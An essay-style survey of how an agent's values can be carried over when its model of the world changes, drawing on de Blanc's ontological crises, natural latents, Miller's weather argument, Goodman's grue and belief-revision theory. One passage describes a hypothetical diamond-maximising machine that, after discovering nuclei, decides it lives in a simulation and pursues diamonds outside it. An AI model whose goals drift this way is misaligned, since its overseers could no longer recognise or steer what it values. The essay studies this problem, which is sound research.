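The result also depends on the choice of divergence. In an online discussion of the paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter complains that the paper does not explain why it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not even symmetric. In the robot example, if we added up the absolute differences between probabilities instead, the best value of *p* would be 1, and all water would be as valuable as holy water.

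### Other objections

Another commenter in the same discussion thinks it is much too early to look for an algorithm, because choosing and upgrading an ontology raises many hard philosophical problems. De Blanc would probably agree in part, since he calls his method ad hoc, notes that it would take too much computation for large ontologies, and says he wants to open the subject rather than close it. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if their states are continuous. The question about sensors matters for the naturalist, because a genetic test is in effect a new sensor.

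*Ontology identification*, a reference page on AI alignment, claims that nobody has a candidate formula for translating utilities. This is too strong, since de Blanc had proposed one for small models. The page's more important objection is that a translation can settle questions of value. Its example is a machine whose goal is to make as many diamonds as possible, where a diamond is defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. When the machine learns about atomic nuclei, it has to decide whether to count carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The page compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees, whose brains have some but not all of the parts of human brains.

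De Blanc's procedure would answer both questions by looking for the old category that best predicts what the thing does. This seems reasonable for carbon-14 but is much less reasonable for chimpanzees, because a category could predict their behaviour well and still be a poor guide to how we should treat them.

The page also describes what might happen without translation. Suppose the diamond machine can only consider universes made of indivisible atoms. If experiments reveal nuclei, its simplest explanation is that a vast computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating the nuclei. The machine would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. Its utility function would be unchanged, but it would no longer assign value to any diamond we could show it.

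### Matching by structure

Researchers who train robots and other AI systems face a similar matching problem when they transfer what a system has learned to a new task or a new body. They often check a pair of maps by translating something into the other system and back. De Blanc reports that in the corridor, this round trip nearly recovers the original square. But *Weakly Supervised Correspondence Learning* (2022) points out that such a check cannot detect two maps that make consistent mistakes. Mistakenly swapping the lamp's states would pass the check, because swapping them twice brings the machine back to where it started. To fix this, the paper adds some data that loosely pair the states and actions of the two systems, which play the same role as the electrician.

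*Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (2019) instead uses several tasks. Each task allows a set of maps, and a good map has to belong to every set, so more tasks usually leave fewer candidates. This would rule out the swap if one task were lighting the lamp and the machine knew how to do that in both models, but then the machine would already know which wiring state to value.

*TERRA* (2026) likewise requires an exact match to preserve rewards as well as the effects of actions. It notes that exact matches hardly ever exist between physically unrelated systems, so it measures how far a map falls short using the *Wasserstein distance*, which accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. When the agent in the corridor moved right from the middle square, the old model gave a total probability of 0.64 to positions one square away from the correct one, so the Wasserstein distance is about 0.64 squares.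 The Kullback–Leibler divergence would have been the same if those wrong predictions had been at the far end of the corridor. The Wasserstein distance is a better measure of prediction error, but the requirement to preserve rewards does not help an agent that has no rewards for its new states yet.

The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to what the naturalist needs, because it transfers people's preferences to a task where nobody has expressed any. People compare *trajectories*, which are records of what a system did, in one task. The method then looks for similar trajectories in the new task using *Gromov–Wasserstein* matching, which compares only the distances between trajectories within each task. Suppose trajectories A, B and C lie along a line in the first task, with A and B 1 apart and B and C 2 apart. In the new task,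 X, Y and Z also lie along a line, with X and Y 2 apart and Y and Z 1 apart. The best matching pairs A with Z, B with Y and C with X, so anyone who preferred A to C should prefer Z to X.

If all the gaps were equal, pairing A with X would work just as well, and the person could end up with either preference. Matching by structure succeeds when the structure is lopsided enough to leave only one good match. Even then, it relies on the assumption that things in similar positions have similar value.

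### Choosing the simplest translation

One could instead choose the simplest new utility function that agrees with the old one. The post *technical model refinement formalism* calls a reward function on the new model a *refactoring* if it agrees with the old reward function wherever new situations correspond to old ones. A *natural* refactoring also meets some standard of simplicity or naturalness. If there is no unique natural refactoring, the change of model *splinters* the reward function.

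The naturalist's clear cases are the survival of both species and the survival of neither, so all four of her repairs are refactorings. The simplest description might be the one that mentions the fewest species, in which case caring only about the pond species and caring only about the common one tie for simplest.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a *linear ontology translation* as a linear function that turns the new model's description of events into the old model's description. When one exists, any value that is a weighted sum of old features can be rewritten as a weighted sum of new ones. The hospital director who switched from symptoms to germs has no such translation, because the number of patients cured of each germ does not determine how many fevers were cured. Recording symptoms as well would again solve the problem, because the director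 could then add up the fevers caused by each germ.

Suppose the naturalist only needs a translation that fits the clear cases. She can then give the pond species any weight *w* and the common species 1 − *w*, since the total is 1 if both survive and 0 if neither does. Statisticians often choose between weights like these by minimising the sum of their squares, which gives each species a weight of ½. But if she minimises the number of species with nonzero weight, *w* must be 0 or 1. Both are standard ways to simplify a formula, and they lead to different repairs.

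The post *reward splintering for ai design* proposes that people extend their values by consistency, conservatism, simplicity and analogy. It accepts that several extensions may remain, and suggests taking "a conservative mix" of them. It is not obvious what such a mix would be for the naturalist. If she averages her four repairs, saving only the pond species is worth 0.625 and saving only the common species is worth 0.375. The pond species scores higher only because her list includes a repair that favours it and none that favours the common one. If she instead gives each outcome the lowest value that any repair gives it, she values saving both species but places no value on saving just one.

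In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the designers write a description of what they value, such as John Smith's health, and the agent looks for something in its learned model that fits the description. This avoids comparing whole models. A description that mentioned light could distinguish the two wiring states if the machine's model included light. But the paper acknowledges that the model may contain nothing that fits the description.

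### Comparing behaviour

None of these methods directly measures how much the agent's values have changed. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) suggests a way to do so by treating the meaning of a goal as the behaviour that would best achieve it. For example, if a designer adds rewards for progress towards a goal, and those rewards take the right mathematical form, the best behaviour stays the same, so on this view the goal has not changed.

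De Blanc's agent has the same actions and signals in both models, so we can compare its behaviour even though the states are different. In the corridor, the best plan before the discovery was to keep moving right, and it still is if the agent now wants to stand at the right end. De Blanc mentions a less plausible alternative, that the agent should now want to stand one square from the right end. It can't stay still there, so it would have to keep stepping back and forth. Measured by behaviour, wanting to stand at the right end is clearly the smaller change.

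However, an agent should often behave differently when its model changes. When the naturalist learned that the threat was a fungus, she switched from building a fence to making visitors wash their boots. To keep her behaviour the same, she would have had to build the fence anyway and adopt a new value to justify it. Behaviour is therefore a good measure only if we can distinguish changes caused by new values from changes caused by new information, and an ontology shift makes this difficult.

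### Natural latents

The strongest recent result identifies cases in which the agent does not need to choose between translations. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study *latents*, which are things a model uses to explain observations without observing them directly. Temperature is one of their examples. Take two well-separated parts of a gas that has settled down in a container. Temperature meets two conditions, at least approximately:

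- *Mediation*: once you know the temperature, the details of one part tell you nothing more about the details of the other.
- *Redundancy*: you can work out the temperature from either part alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Suppose an old model and a new one make the same predictions about the two parts, and the new model's latents also satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the old latent is natural, the new latents determine its value.

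The exact case has a short proof. Given the values of the new latents, the two parts of the gas are independent by mediation. We can calculate the old latent from either part by redundancy, and the two answers always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither can vary, so the old latent has just one possible value given the new ones.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. A new model could use the full details of the first part as its latent, since these trivially satisfy mediation. We would then have to be able to calculate the old latent from the first part alone. The same is true of the second part, so the old latent must satisfy redundancy. Natural latents are also minimal, because any other latent that satisfies mediation contains at least as much information.

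The paper does not discuss utilities, but applying it to them is simple. If an agent's utility depends only on a natural latent, the agent can calculate that latent from its new model and keep the same utilities. This may help with de Blanc's original case, in which an agent wanted to keep a region at a certain temperature and then lost its concept of an atom. As long as its quantum model makes the same predictions about the gas, the agent can still work out the temperature. The swap cannot happen either, because different temperatures lead to different observations. There is no such guarantee for the holiness of water or for the state of the lamp, which affects nothing the machine observes.

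The theorem also has an approximate version. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually agree, so either batch almost determines the first result, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result, on average. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of being fair. The result for such a coin is close to a toss-up, but these coins are rare, so the average is small.

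An average like this can hide failures in the cases that matter most to the agent. Suppose the naturalist surveys the pond and the rest of the valley every year, and has always found spotted frogs in both. As long as she expects the frogs in the two places to survive or die out together, she can learn from either survey whether "the spotted frog" survives, so her old concept is close to a natural latent. In her new model, one species can die out without the other. If she thinks this is unlikely, the guarantee still holds approximately, and her old concept translates well on average. But the translation can fail when only one species dies out, and she needs it for that case.

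## Dependence on how the old values were represented

The repair that looks smallest to the naturalist depends on how she happened to word her old goal, even though the different wordings meant the same to her before the geneticists came. A rule is *representation-dependent* if its result changes when we describe the same content differently. This is a serious fault in a rule about minimal change, because an agent has little reason to make the smallest change if different wording would have made that same change the largest. Philosophers of science met the same problem in the 1970s, when they tried to measure how close a theory is to the truth.

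### Miller's argument about the weather

Karl Popper wanted to explain how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. He proposed, roughly, that a theory is closer than its rival if it adds true consequences to the rival's without adding false ones, or removes false ones without removing true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller each proved that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another by this standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why Popper’s definition of truthlikeness fails* gives the main step. Suppose a false theory implies some truth that its rival does not. It also implies some falsehood, so it implies the conjunction of the two, which is a falsehood that the rival does not imply. Rott notes that his result about candidate revisions resembles this one.

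Tichý suggested counting a theory's mistakes about a few basic facts instead. Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy. The theory that it is cold, rainy and windy contains one mistake, and the theory that it is cold, dry and still contains three, so the first is closer to the truth.

Miller objected that the count depends on which facts we treat as basic. He introduced two new words for the weather. It is "Minnesotan" if it is hot if and only if it is rainy, which means either hot and rainy or cold and dry. It is "Arizonan" if it is hot if and only if it is windy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy translates three theories into the new words:

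| Theory | Mistakes | The same theory in Miller's words | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Not hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Not hot, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Not hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The truth is now "hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan", and the theory that used to be closest to it is furthest away. Miller's words look contrived because we have to define them using "if and only if". Someone who had grown up with them could make the same complaint about our words, since they would have to define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan".

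### The same argument about goals

Suppose a film-maker wants to shoot a scene on a hot, rainy, windy day. He then learns that his crew is free only in winter, so the day will have to be cold. If he gives up as few of his requirements as possible, it seems that he should look for a cold day that is rainy and windy. But he could also have described the day he wanted in Miller's words, or in a mixture of the two vocabularies:

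| His requirements | What he keeps | The day he now wants |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy | Rainy, windy | Cold, rainy, windy |
| Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | Minnesotan, Arizonan | Cold, dry, still |
| Hot, rainy, Arizonan | Rainy, Arizonan | Cold, rainy, still |
| Hot, Minnesotan, windy | Minnesotan, windy | Cold, dry, windy |

All four lists describe the same kind of day, and he gives up exactly one requirement from each. Depending on which list he starts with, he could end up choosing any kind of cold day.

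He could be cautious and keep only what all the descriptions agree on. They agree only that the day will be cold, so he would stop caring about rain and wind. This is an amnesic revision, like the one Rott found for an agent who keeps only what all her candidate revisions share.

Counting changes in everyday words is not always enough, because the natural description of a situation can include an "if and only if". Parikh (1999) gives an example in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*. His children Vikram and Uma have gone to a movie together, so he believes that Vikram is home if and only if Uma is, and he thinks that they are not home yet. If he finds Uma at home, he should conclude that Vikram is home too, because he was surer that they were together than that Vikram was out.

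The same can happen with goals. Suppose a father wants both children home for dinner, then learns that Uma will be stuck at the cinema until late. If his two requirements were "Vikram is home" and "Uma is home", the smallest change is to want Vikram home without her. If they were "Uma is home" and "the children are together", the smallest change is to want Vikram to wait with her. Either could be sensible, and we can't tell which is right for him just from knowing that he wanted both children home.

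### Goodman's "grue"

Nelson Goodman had made a similar point about prediction. An object is *grue* if someone examines it before the year 2100 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we expect emeralds to keep being green, we will predict that the first one dug up in 2100 will be green, but if we expect them to keep being grue, we will predict that it will be blue.

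*Not Enough There There* (Titelbaum 2010) generalises Goodman's argument to any relation that determines when a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. Such a relation treats all properties alike if the evidence favours neither hypothesis whenever swapping some predicates exchanges the two hypotheses and leaves the evidence unchanged. Titelbaum proves that, under a relation that treats all properties alike, evidence never favours either of two hypotheses when they and the evidence are logically independent. This is because we can always construct a language in which such a swap is possible, however we originally described the hypotheses and evidence.

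This applies to informal judgement as much as to formal rules. As Titelbaum puts it, evidence rules out some possibilities but cannot also rank the ones that remain. If some of them seem closer than others, it is because of how we had arranged them beforehand.

### A proof that ignoring descriptions leads to amnesia

One could require that belief revision not depend at all on how the beliefs are described. In *Model Transformations for Ranking Functions and Total Preorders*, Haldimann and Beierle (2022) represent a change of description as a one-to-one matching between the possible worlds of two languages. They call a revision rule *language independent* if revising and then translating gives the same result as translating and then revising.

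Suppose a rule is language independent and uses nothing but the agent's belief set and the news. Suppose also that the number of worlds is finite, and that the news is consistent but contradicts what she believes. Let *K* now stand for the set of worlds compatible with her beliefs and *N* for the set compatible with the news. These sets do not overlap. We can then argue as follows:

1. Pick any two worlds in *N*, and consider the translation that swaps them and leaves every other world alone.
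2. Neither world is in *K*, so the swap does not affect her beliefs. Both are in *N*, so it does not affect the news either.
3. The rule therefore has the same inputs before and after the swap, and must give the same result. But language independence says that the swap also translates the first result into the second. The result can stay the same only if it includes both worlds or neither.
4. Since this is true of any two worlds in *N*, the result includes all of them or none. It has to include at least one, because the new beliefs must be consistent, so it includes them all.

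The agent is left with only the news and its consequences. So a revision rule of this kind must either depend on how we describe the agent's beliefs or cause this loss whenever the news contradicts them.

Haldimann and Beierle's results fit this pattern. They show that the *trivial update* is language independent. This rule adds the news to the old beliefs if the two are consistent, and otherwise keeps only the news. A rule proposed by Mukesh Dalal does depend on the language because, like Tichý's measure, it counts the basic sentences on which two worlds differ.

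They also find that some rules are language independent without being amnesic. One such rule, which Rott criticised, changes the agent's ordering of worlds as little as possible. The proof does not apply to this rule because the rule takes the ordering as an input. Swapping two worlds in *N* changes the agent's ordering unless she ranked them equally, so the proof's second step fails. A language-independent rule can favour some worlds in *N* over others as long as the agent already did.

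This is a good answer for beliefs but less useful for goals. The film-maker had only a goal, not a ranking of all eight kinds of weather by how much he wanted them. With such a ranking, he could pick the best cold day and would not need to revise anything.

The naturalist has a similar problem. She has only the utilities of the two clear cases, 1 if both species survive and 0 if neither does. Swapping "only the pond species survives" with "only the common species survives" doesn't change these utilities, so a rule that doesn't depend on how outcomes are described must give the two outcomes the same utility. This excludes the repair in which she cares only about the pond species, and allows the other three. The exclusion is not obviously right, because she had a reason to care more about the pond species, which lives in just one pond and could easily vanish. The rule can reflect this reason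 only if we add it to the description of what she cares about.

### Renaming and splitting alternatives

Preference orderings avoid part of the problem because they already distinguish between alternatives. The diner in the earlier example prefers Afghan to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, and then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. Renaming the restaurants cannot change which revisions are minimal, since every reversed pair stays reversed under the new names. We also cannot repeat the proof by swapping two restaurants, because the swap would change her old ordering.

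But counting pairs does depend on how many alternatives there are. The diner faced a tie between moving the Afghan restaurant to the bottom and moving the Chinese one to the top. Suppose she discovers that the Afghan restaurant is really two restaurants that share a door, and likes both equally. The tie disappears:

| How she divides up the alternatives | Pairs reversed if Afghan moves to the bottom | Pairs reversed if Chinese moves to the top |
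|---|---|---|
| Three restaurants | 2 | 2 |
| Afghan counts as two | 4 | 3 |
| Chinese counts as two | 3 | 4 |
| Bangladeshi counts as two | 3 | 3 |

She should now move the Chinese restaurant up. If the Chinese restaurant had been the double one, she should have moved the Afghan one down instead. The food is the same in both cases, and she doesn't care about the difference between the two halves. Minimal change gives a single answer if she learns about the shared door the day before her taste changes, but a tie if she learns about it the day after.

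We could repair the count by giving each half of a split restaurant a weight of ½ and weighting each comparison by the product of its two alternatives' weights. With the Afghan restaurant split, both revisions would then have a weighted count of 2, as they did before the split. But this fixes the problem only by preserving the diner's old way of dividing up the alternatives. Someone who had always thought of the two halves as separate restaurants would have no reason to give each of them half the weight of the Bangladeshi one.

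A rule that does not count preferences depends less on how they are represented. If she keeps whichever of her old preferences she holds more firmly, splitting a restaurant in two makes no difference, provided she feels as firmly about each half as she did about the whole. That assumption is reasonable for two restaurants she likes equally, but harder to justify when the two halves may matter differently, as with the naturalist's two species.

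### Respecting only some translations

A revision rule whose results don't depend on how the old beliefs are translated has to discard many of those beliefs, but we could require this independence for only some translations. For example, it seems reasonable that an agent's conclusions should not depend on whether we write "rainy" or "wet", or on whether we treat "rainy" or "not rainy" as the basic sentence.

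Marquis and Schwind, in *Lost in Translation*, study families of translations like these, which replace each basic symbol with some expression. They find that a revision rule can be rational by the usual standards and still give different results under even the most basic non-trivial family. This can happen because the AGM postulates allow any ordering of worlds. For example, an agent who has to give up one of two beliefs could always drop the one whose symbol comes later in the alphabet, so renaming the symbols could change her choice. *Surprise Minimization Revision Operators* (2021) rules this out with a separate postulate that renaming the basic sentences must not affect the result.

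Marquis and Schwind also compare two ways of measuring how far apart worlds are. *Hamming distance* is the number of basic sentences on which two worlds differ, as in Tichý's count. Rules based on it pass the basic test, but are robust under fewer translations than rules based on *drastic distance*, which is 0 between a world and itself and 1 between any two different worlds. Drastic distance is so robust because it contains so little information. It makes every world outside the agent's old beliefs equally far away, so minimising it gives the trivial update.

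In the weather example, few translations preserve Hamming distance. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to match the eight kinds of weather with the eight lines of a truth table in another language. Only 48 of them keep the number of differences between every two kinds the same, and Miller's translation is not among them. These 48 combine one of the six ways to order the three basic sentences with one of the eight ways to choose which of them to negate.

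Probabilistic inference has the same problem, and some researchers have responded in the same way. According to *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, several standard methods for choosing probabilities give the same answers when things are renamed. A later study of default reasoning considers independence from representation relative to a chosen set of translations.

The difficulty is choosing the collection. If the film-maker respects only the 48 translations that reorder or negate "hot", "rainy" and "windy", he has already decided that those are his basic terms. Someone who started with "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" would have a different collection of 48. For that person, exchanging "hot" and "Minnesotan" only renames terms, but in the film-maker's terms it turns "windy" into "rainy if and only if windy".

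Even the right collection would not determine what the film-maker should do. If he respects the 48 translations based on our words, he has to treat losing only the rain the same as losing only the wind. This allows him to choose a cold, rainy, windy day, but it also allows a policy of choosing the cold day that differs most from his old goal, which would be a dry, still one. To rule out that policy, we still need to assume that smaller differences are better.

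### Are some properties more natural than others?

Many people would reply that "hot", "rainy" and "windy", unlike Miller's words, refer to real features of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of this view in which some properties are absolutely basic and science gradually discovers which ones. If so, distances should be measured using only those properties.

Titelbaum objects that an agent could not find out which properties are natural. Nothing she observes implies that green is natural and grue is not, so she has to decide which view her evidence favours. But by his theorem, her evidence cannot favour either view unless she already treats some properties as special. Trusting the words with the longest history does not solve this. A late eighteenth-century chemist may have wondered whether "phlogiston" or the newer word "oxygen" described something real,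 and the older word was the wrong choice.

Titelbaum also considers whether an agent could start with a list of special properties and some opinions about what her evidence favours, and adjust each to fit the other until they agree. The result may depend on where she starts. If everyone reaches the same result wherever they start, the method of adjustment must itself favour certain properties. Titelbaum suggests giving up the idea that what evidence favours is independent of the person who has it.

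That conclusion is easier to accept for values, since nobody expects the naturalist's goals to be independent of what she is like. But naturalness seems less relevant to values. Genetics may show that each of the two species is a more natural category than "spotted frog", but that does not settle whether she should care about each of them. Someone who loved the sound of the frogs on summer nights could reasonably keep valuing spotted frogs of either kind, even if the category is unimportant in biology.

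### Denying that the descriptions are equivalent

Tichý gave Miller a different reply, denying that "hot, rainy and windy" and "hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan" express the same proposition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each set of basic terms arranges the possibilities in a space where neighbours differ on just one term. "Cold, rainy and windy" is next to the truth in our space, but its supposed translation is at the opposite corner from the truth in Miller's. If a possibility's identity depends partly on which possibilities are next to it, then "hot, rainy and windy" and "cold, rainy and windy" cannot both have exact translations in Miller's terms, and the distances can differ without contradiction.

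Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, defends a version of this reply and compares sets of basic concepts to systems of measurement. An object one metre away is not one yard away, and it would be absurd to demand the same number in both units. On this view, closeness to the truth is always relative to a system of basic concepts, so we should express all the theories in one system before comparing them.

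The comparison with units leaves out the problem in Miller's example. Changing from metres to yards changes the numbers but not which of two objects is nearer, whereas changing to Miller's words reverses the order. For theories, we might accept this and always say which system we are using. But the film-maker has to choose a day, and he needs to know whether to pack for rain.

Raclavský's advice is even harder to follow after an ontology shift, since the agent then has two systems of concepts. The hospital director who switched from symptoms to germs ended up with two conflicting sets of values. Saying that each set is right relative to its own system would not help the director decide whom to treat.

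### What the old wording might record

The way an agent words her commitments may reflect how she holds them, although we have so far treated differences in wording as accidental. This is one reason to use belief bases instead of belief sets. Some theories of belief bases drop the requirement that logically equivalent bases be revised in the same way. *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (2021), for example, develops a version of the AGM approach that replaces this requirement with a weaker postulate.

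When the woman hears that the bakery is closed, her base determines whether she goes on believing that the buses are running. The result does not depend on which words we use, though it may look like representation dependence. Suppose her basic beliefs are *p*, "the bakery is open", and *q*, "the buses are running". Let *s* stand for "*p* if and only if *q*", and describe her using only *p* and *s*. Her basic beliefs become *p* and "*p* if and only if *s*". When she learns that *p* is false, she keeps the second belief and concludes that *s* is false too. If *p* and *s* are both false, *q* must be true, so she still thinks that the buses are running. The result depends on which of her beliefs are basic, and we can translate that into any language along with the beliefs themselves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one could also represent the difference between two bases by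 giving a single belief set two different selection functions.

The father whose daughter is stuck at the cinema could settle his problem in this way. If he wanted the children together for its own sake, he should keep that as one of his basic goals. If he wanted each of them home for a separate reason, he should still want Vikram home. He can probably find out which is true of him by thinking about why he wanted them home.

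However, revising a base can give different results depending on how the goals happen to be written. Suppose a woman wants a left shoe and a right shoe, then learns that the shop has no left ones. If her base lists the shoes as separate goals, she will still want the right shoe. If it contains the single goal "a left shoe and a right shoe", she will give up the whole goal, which is much more sensible. But she could easily have put the shoes on separate lines of a shopping list without meaning that she wanted either one alone. We can correct the list because we know that shoes are worn in pairs. The wording of a goal is good evidence of what someone wanted only if they would have worded it differently had they wanted something else.

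The naturalist's wording probably fails this test. Before the discovery, she had not thought of any case that would separate wanting spotted frogs in the valley from wanting the valley to keep its species of spotted frog. If she happened to write the first in her diary, her choice of words may reflect her writing style more than what she valued. She might do better to look at her reasons for caring about the frogs, as the father did, though those reasons could be ambiguous in the same way. For instance, she may have wanted to protect "the valley's wildlife" without ever deciding whether this meant its species or its animals.

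### Parikh's separate subjects

An agent can often tell which of her commitments are unrelated, even if she cannot say which are basic. Parikh uses this to extend AGM theory. He points out that the theory's basic postulates allow the trivial update, under which learning where his children are could make him forget his beliefs about an election in India. He regards this as clearly unsatisfactory.

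Parikh divides a theory into separate subjects. Two groups of basic sentences *split* a theory if the whole theory follows from two statements, one using only the first group and the other using only the second. For example, if someone believes only that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful, her theory splits into a part about Barbara and a part about Susan. Parikh's axiom P says that if new information concerns only one part, she should revise that part and keep the other. If she meets Susan and decides that Susan is not beautiful, she should still believe that Barbara is rich. The axiom would not require this if she had believed that Barbara made her money as the agent for Susan, a beautiful model, because the two beliefs would then be connected.

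The axiom excludes the trivial update, and Parikh proves that some revision rule satisfies both it and the six basic AGM postulates. He also proves that every theory has a unique finest split, which divides it into the smallest possible separate parts. Minimal change lacked a way to protect old beliefs without a full entrenchment ordering, and these results seem to provide one.

But the finest split is unique only for a given choice of basic sentences, and Parikh acknowledges that we could choose others. In Haldimann and Beierle's example, two computer programs are usually both online or both offline, but a badly configured firewall sometimes blocks just one. Suppose someone believes that exactly one program is online. This belief does not split if the basic sentences are "the first program is online" and "the second program is online", but it does if they are "the first program is online"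 and "the firewall is blocking exactly one program", because it is then entirely about the firewall.

Haldimann and Beierle propose a broader postulate that applies axiom P to any split that appears under some translation. In full generality, this postulate is too strong. Suppose the woman who believed that the bakery was open and the buses were running learns that the bakery is closed. If the basic sentences are "the bakery is open" and "the buses are running", her beliefs split into those two, and she must still believe that the buses are running. If the basic sentences are "the bakery is open" and "the bakery is open if and only if the buses are running", her beliefs also split, and she must keep the second, which now implies that the buses are not running. No consistent revision can satisfy both requirements, so she has to decide which split to respect.

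This is often easy in practice. Suppose the naturalist also wants the village choir to survive. She could describe her two goals as "the frog survives" and "the frog survives if and only if the choir does", but she has never connected frogs and choirs in that way. If she had to give up on the frog, she would have no reason to wish for the end of the choir. Parikh's axiom is plausible as long as the basic sentences reflect what the agent herself treats as separate. It then protects much of what she values from news about unrelated matters.

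Parikh's axiom does much less to protect the value that the news is about. When news contradicts a theory, the rule in his proof applies the trivial update to the affected part and leaves the rest alone. He notes that one could use a better rule for the affected part, but the axiom does not specify one. In the naturalist's case, the affected part is what she wanted for the spotted frog. None of her four repairs affects the choir, so the axiom permits all of them.

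## Conservatism as a norm for values

Even if the naturalist settled on a measure of change and found that one of her four repairs was the smallest, she could still ask why a smaller change should be better. Grüne-Yanoff answers with a *principle of preference conservatism*. If someone prefers A to B, consistently with her other preferences, she is justified in continuing to do so unless something defeats the preference. Better reasons against holding the preference than for holding it would defeat it, and so would equally good reasons against it if she can consistently give it up.

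Grüne-Yanoff counts the shared chef in the restaurant example as a defeater, so the principle no longer protects the diner's preference for Bangladeshi food over Chinese. But the clause about defeaters may count too many things as defeaters. Someone who simply likes chocolate ice cream better than strawberry may have no reasons on either side. If that counts as having equally good reasons, the principle does not protect her taste and covers only preferences that she already has good reasons to hold.

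The principle is also weaker than the advice to change as little as possible, because it only permits people to keep their preferences, whereas Grüne-Yanoff takes it to forbid unnecessary changes. Someone can be justified in keeping an old sofa and still do nothing wrong by replacing it.

After an ontology shift, the permission is of limited use. The naturalist may keep preferring the survival of "the spotted frog" to its extinction. But she had no preference about the survival of just one species, so the principle has nothing to protect in that case. Any help from the principle would have to come from the grounds that Grüne-Yanoff offers for it.

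### Cost, stored reasoning and plans

One argument for conservatism about values is that revising preferences takes effort. People have to work out what their new preferences commit them to, and then bring themselves to want different things. Grüne-Yanoff expects both tasks to take more effort as the number of changes rises.

Arguments from ease of computation do not always favour small changes. Alechina and colleagues proved that finding the smallest contraction of a set of preferences can be computationally very hard, but it is easy to discard everything that conflicts with new information. Millgram (1991) is also suspicious of this kind of argument, which the philosopher Gilbert Harman used to defend a theory of belief. A *hardness argument*, as Millgram calls it, concludes that one of two methods must be the rational one because the other is too hard, but both methods could be bad.

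The effort of coming to want different things still matters after an ontology shift, but it need not favour the repair closest to the old value. The naturalist's feelings already respond to any spotted frog she sees, so wanting spotted frogs of either sort would probably take her the least effort. A machine that stores its utilities in a table could adopt any of the four repairs equally easily.

Another reason for conservatism about preferences is that they preserve the conclusions of past reasoning, which people often forget. Suppose the naturalist has long preferred spending money on the valley's ponds to spending it on its streams, but no longer remembers why. She may have reasoned that ponds support more kinds of wildlife, which is still as good a reason as before. Or she may have reasoned that frogs from a healthy pond could restock the rest of the valley, which is wrong if the pond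 has its own species. She cannot tell whether her forgotten reasoning relied on the old ontology. She also has no stored reasoning on the question that distinguishes her four repairs, because she never considered one species surviving without the other.

Grüne-Yanoff's remaining reason for conservatism is that preferences need to be stable because they are part of a person's identity and people check their long-term plans against them. This reason seems to survive an ontology shift fairly well. The naturalist has looked after the frogs for twenty years, and she might reasonably want a repair that lets her go on being the person who does. All four repairs allow that, so her identity doesn't help her choose between them. Her plans may help more. If she has just agreed to monitor the pond for the next ten years, caring about the pond species would disrupt her plans least. The repair that takes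 the least effort could then differ from the one that least disrupts her plans, and neither has to be the smallest change by the measure she started with.

Stability also matters more after a revision than during it. If the naturalist changes her mind every spring, she will not do much for either species. This gives her a reason to stick to whichever repair she chooses, but not a reason to choose one over another.

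### Conservatism about belief

Philosophers have a longer-running debate about whether believing something gives a person any reason to go on believing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* distinguishes three versions of the view that it does:

- *Perseverance conservatism*: you may keep a belief as long as you have no special reason to give it up.
- *Differential conservatism*: you may keep a hypothesis even after learning of rivals that fit the evidence equally well.
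- *Generation conservatism*: holding a belief gives it some justification.

Harman defended the first by arguing that people lose track of their evidence, so if justified belief required remembering it, most of their beliefs would be unjustified. For instance, you probably don't remember where you learned that India has more people than the United States.

David Christensen replied in 1994 that the belief about India is reasonable because your background beliefs support it, not because of conservatism. You think you got it from a reliable source, and nobody has ever contradicted you. He contrasts this with a case in which you toss a coin, it rolls out of sight, and you decide to believe that it landed tails. You have no special reason to give that belief up, but it is plainly unjustified. Hamid Vahid, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, objects that the coin is not a case of forgotten evidence,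 since there was never any evidence to forget. He also doubts that the India case is one, because you still remember having had a good source.

McCain (2008), in *The virtues of epistemic conservatism*, defends a version with two conditions for defeat. You lose your justification for a belief if you have better reasons to believe the opposite, or if your reasons are equally good on both sides and the opposite fits at least as well with your other beliefs. This deals with the coin, because heads would fit just as well as tails. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the justification now comes mainly from evidence and coherence, and very little of it from the mere fact of believing something. One could say the same about Grüne-Yanoff's principle, which is even less protective. McCain lets a belief survive an even balance of reasons if it fits better with your other beliefs, but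 Grüne-Yanoff's clause makes no such exception for preferences.

Conservatism about belief may be most defensible when applied to memory. In *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, McGrath argues that neither of the two standard accounts of why we may trust our memories works, and that a conservative account does better. But McGrath thinks conservatism survives the objections only with qualifications, and that the qualified version is no longer the powerful answer to scepticism that some had hoped for.

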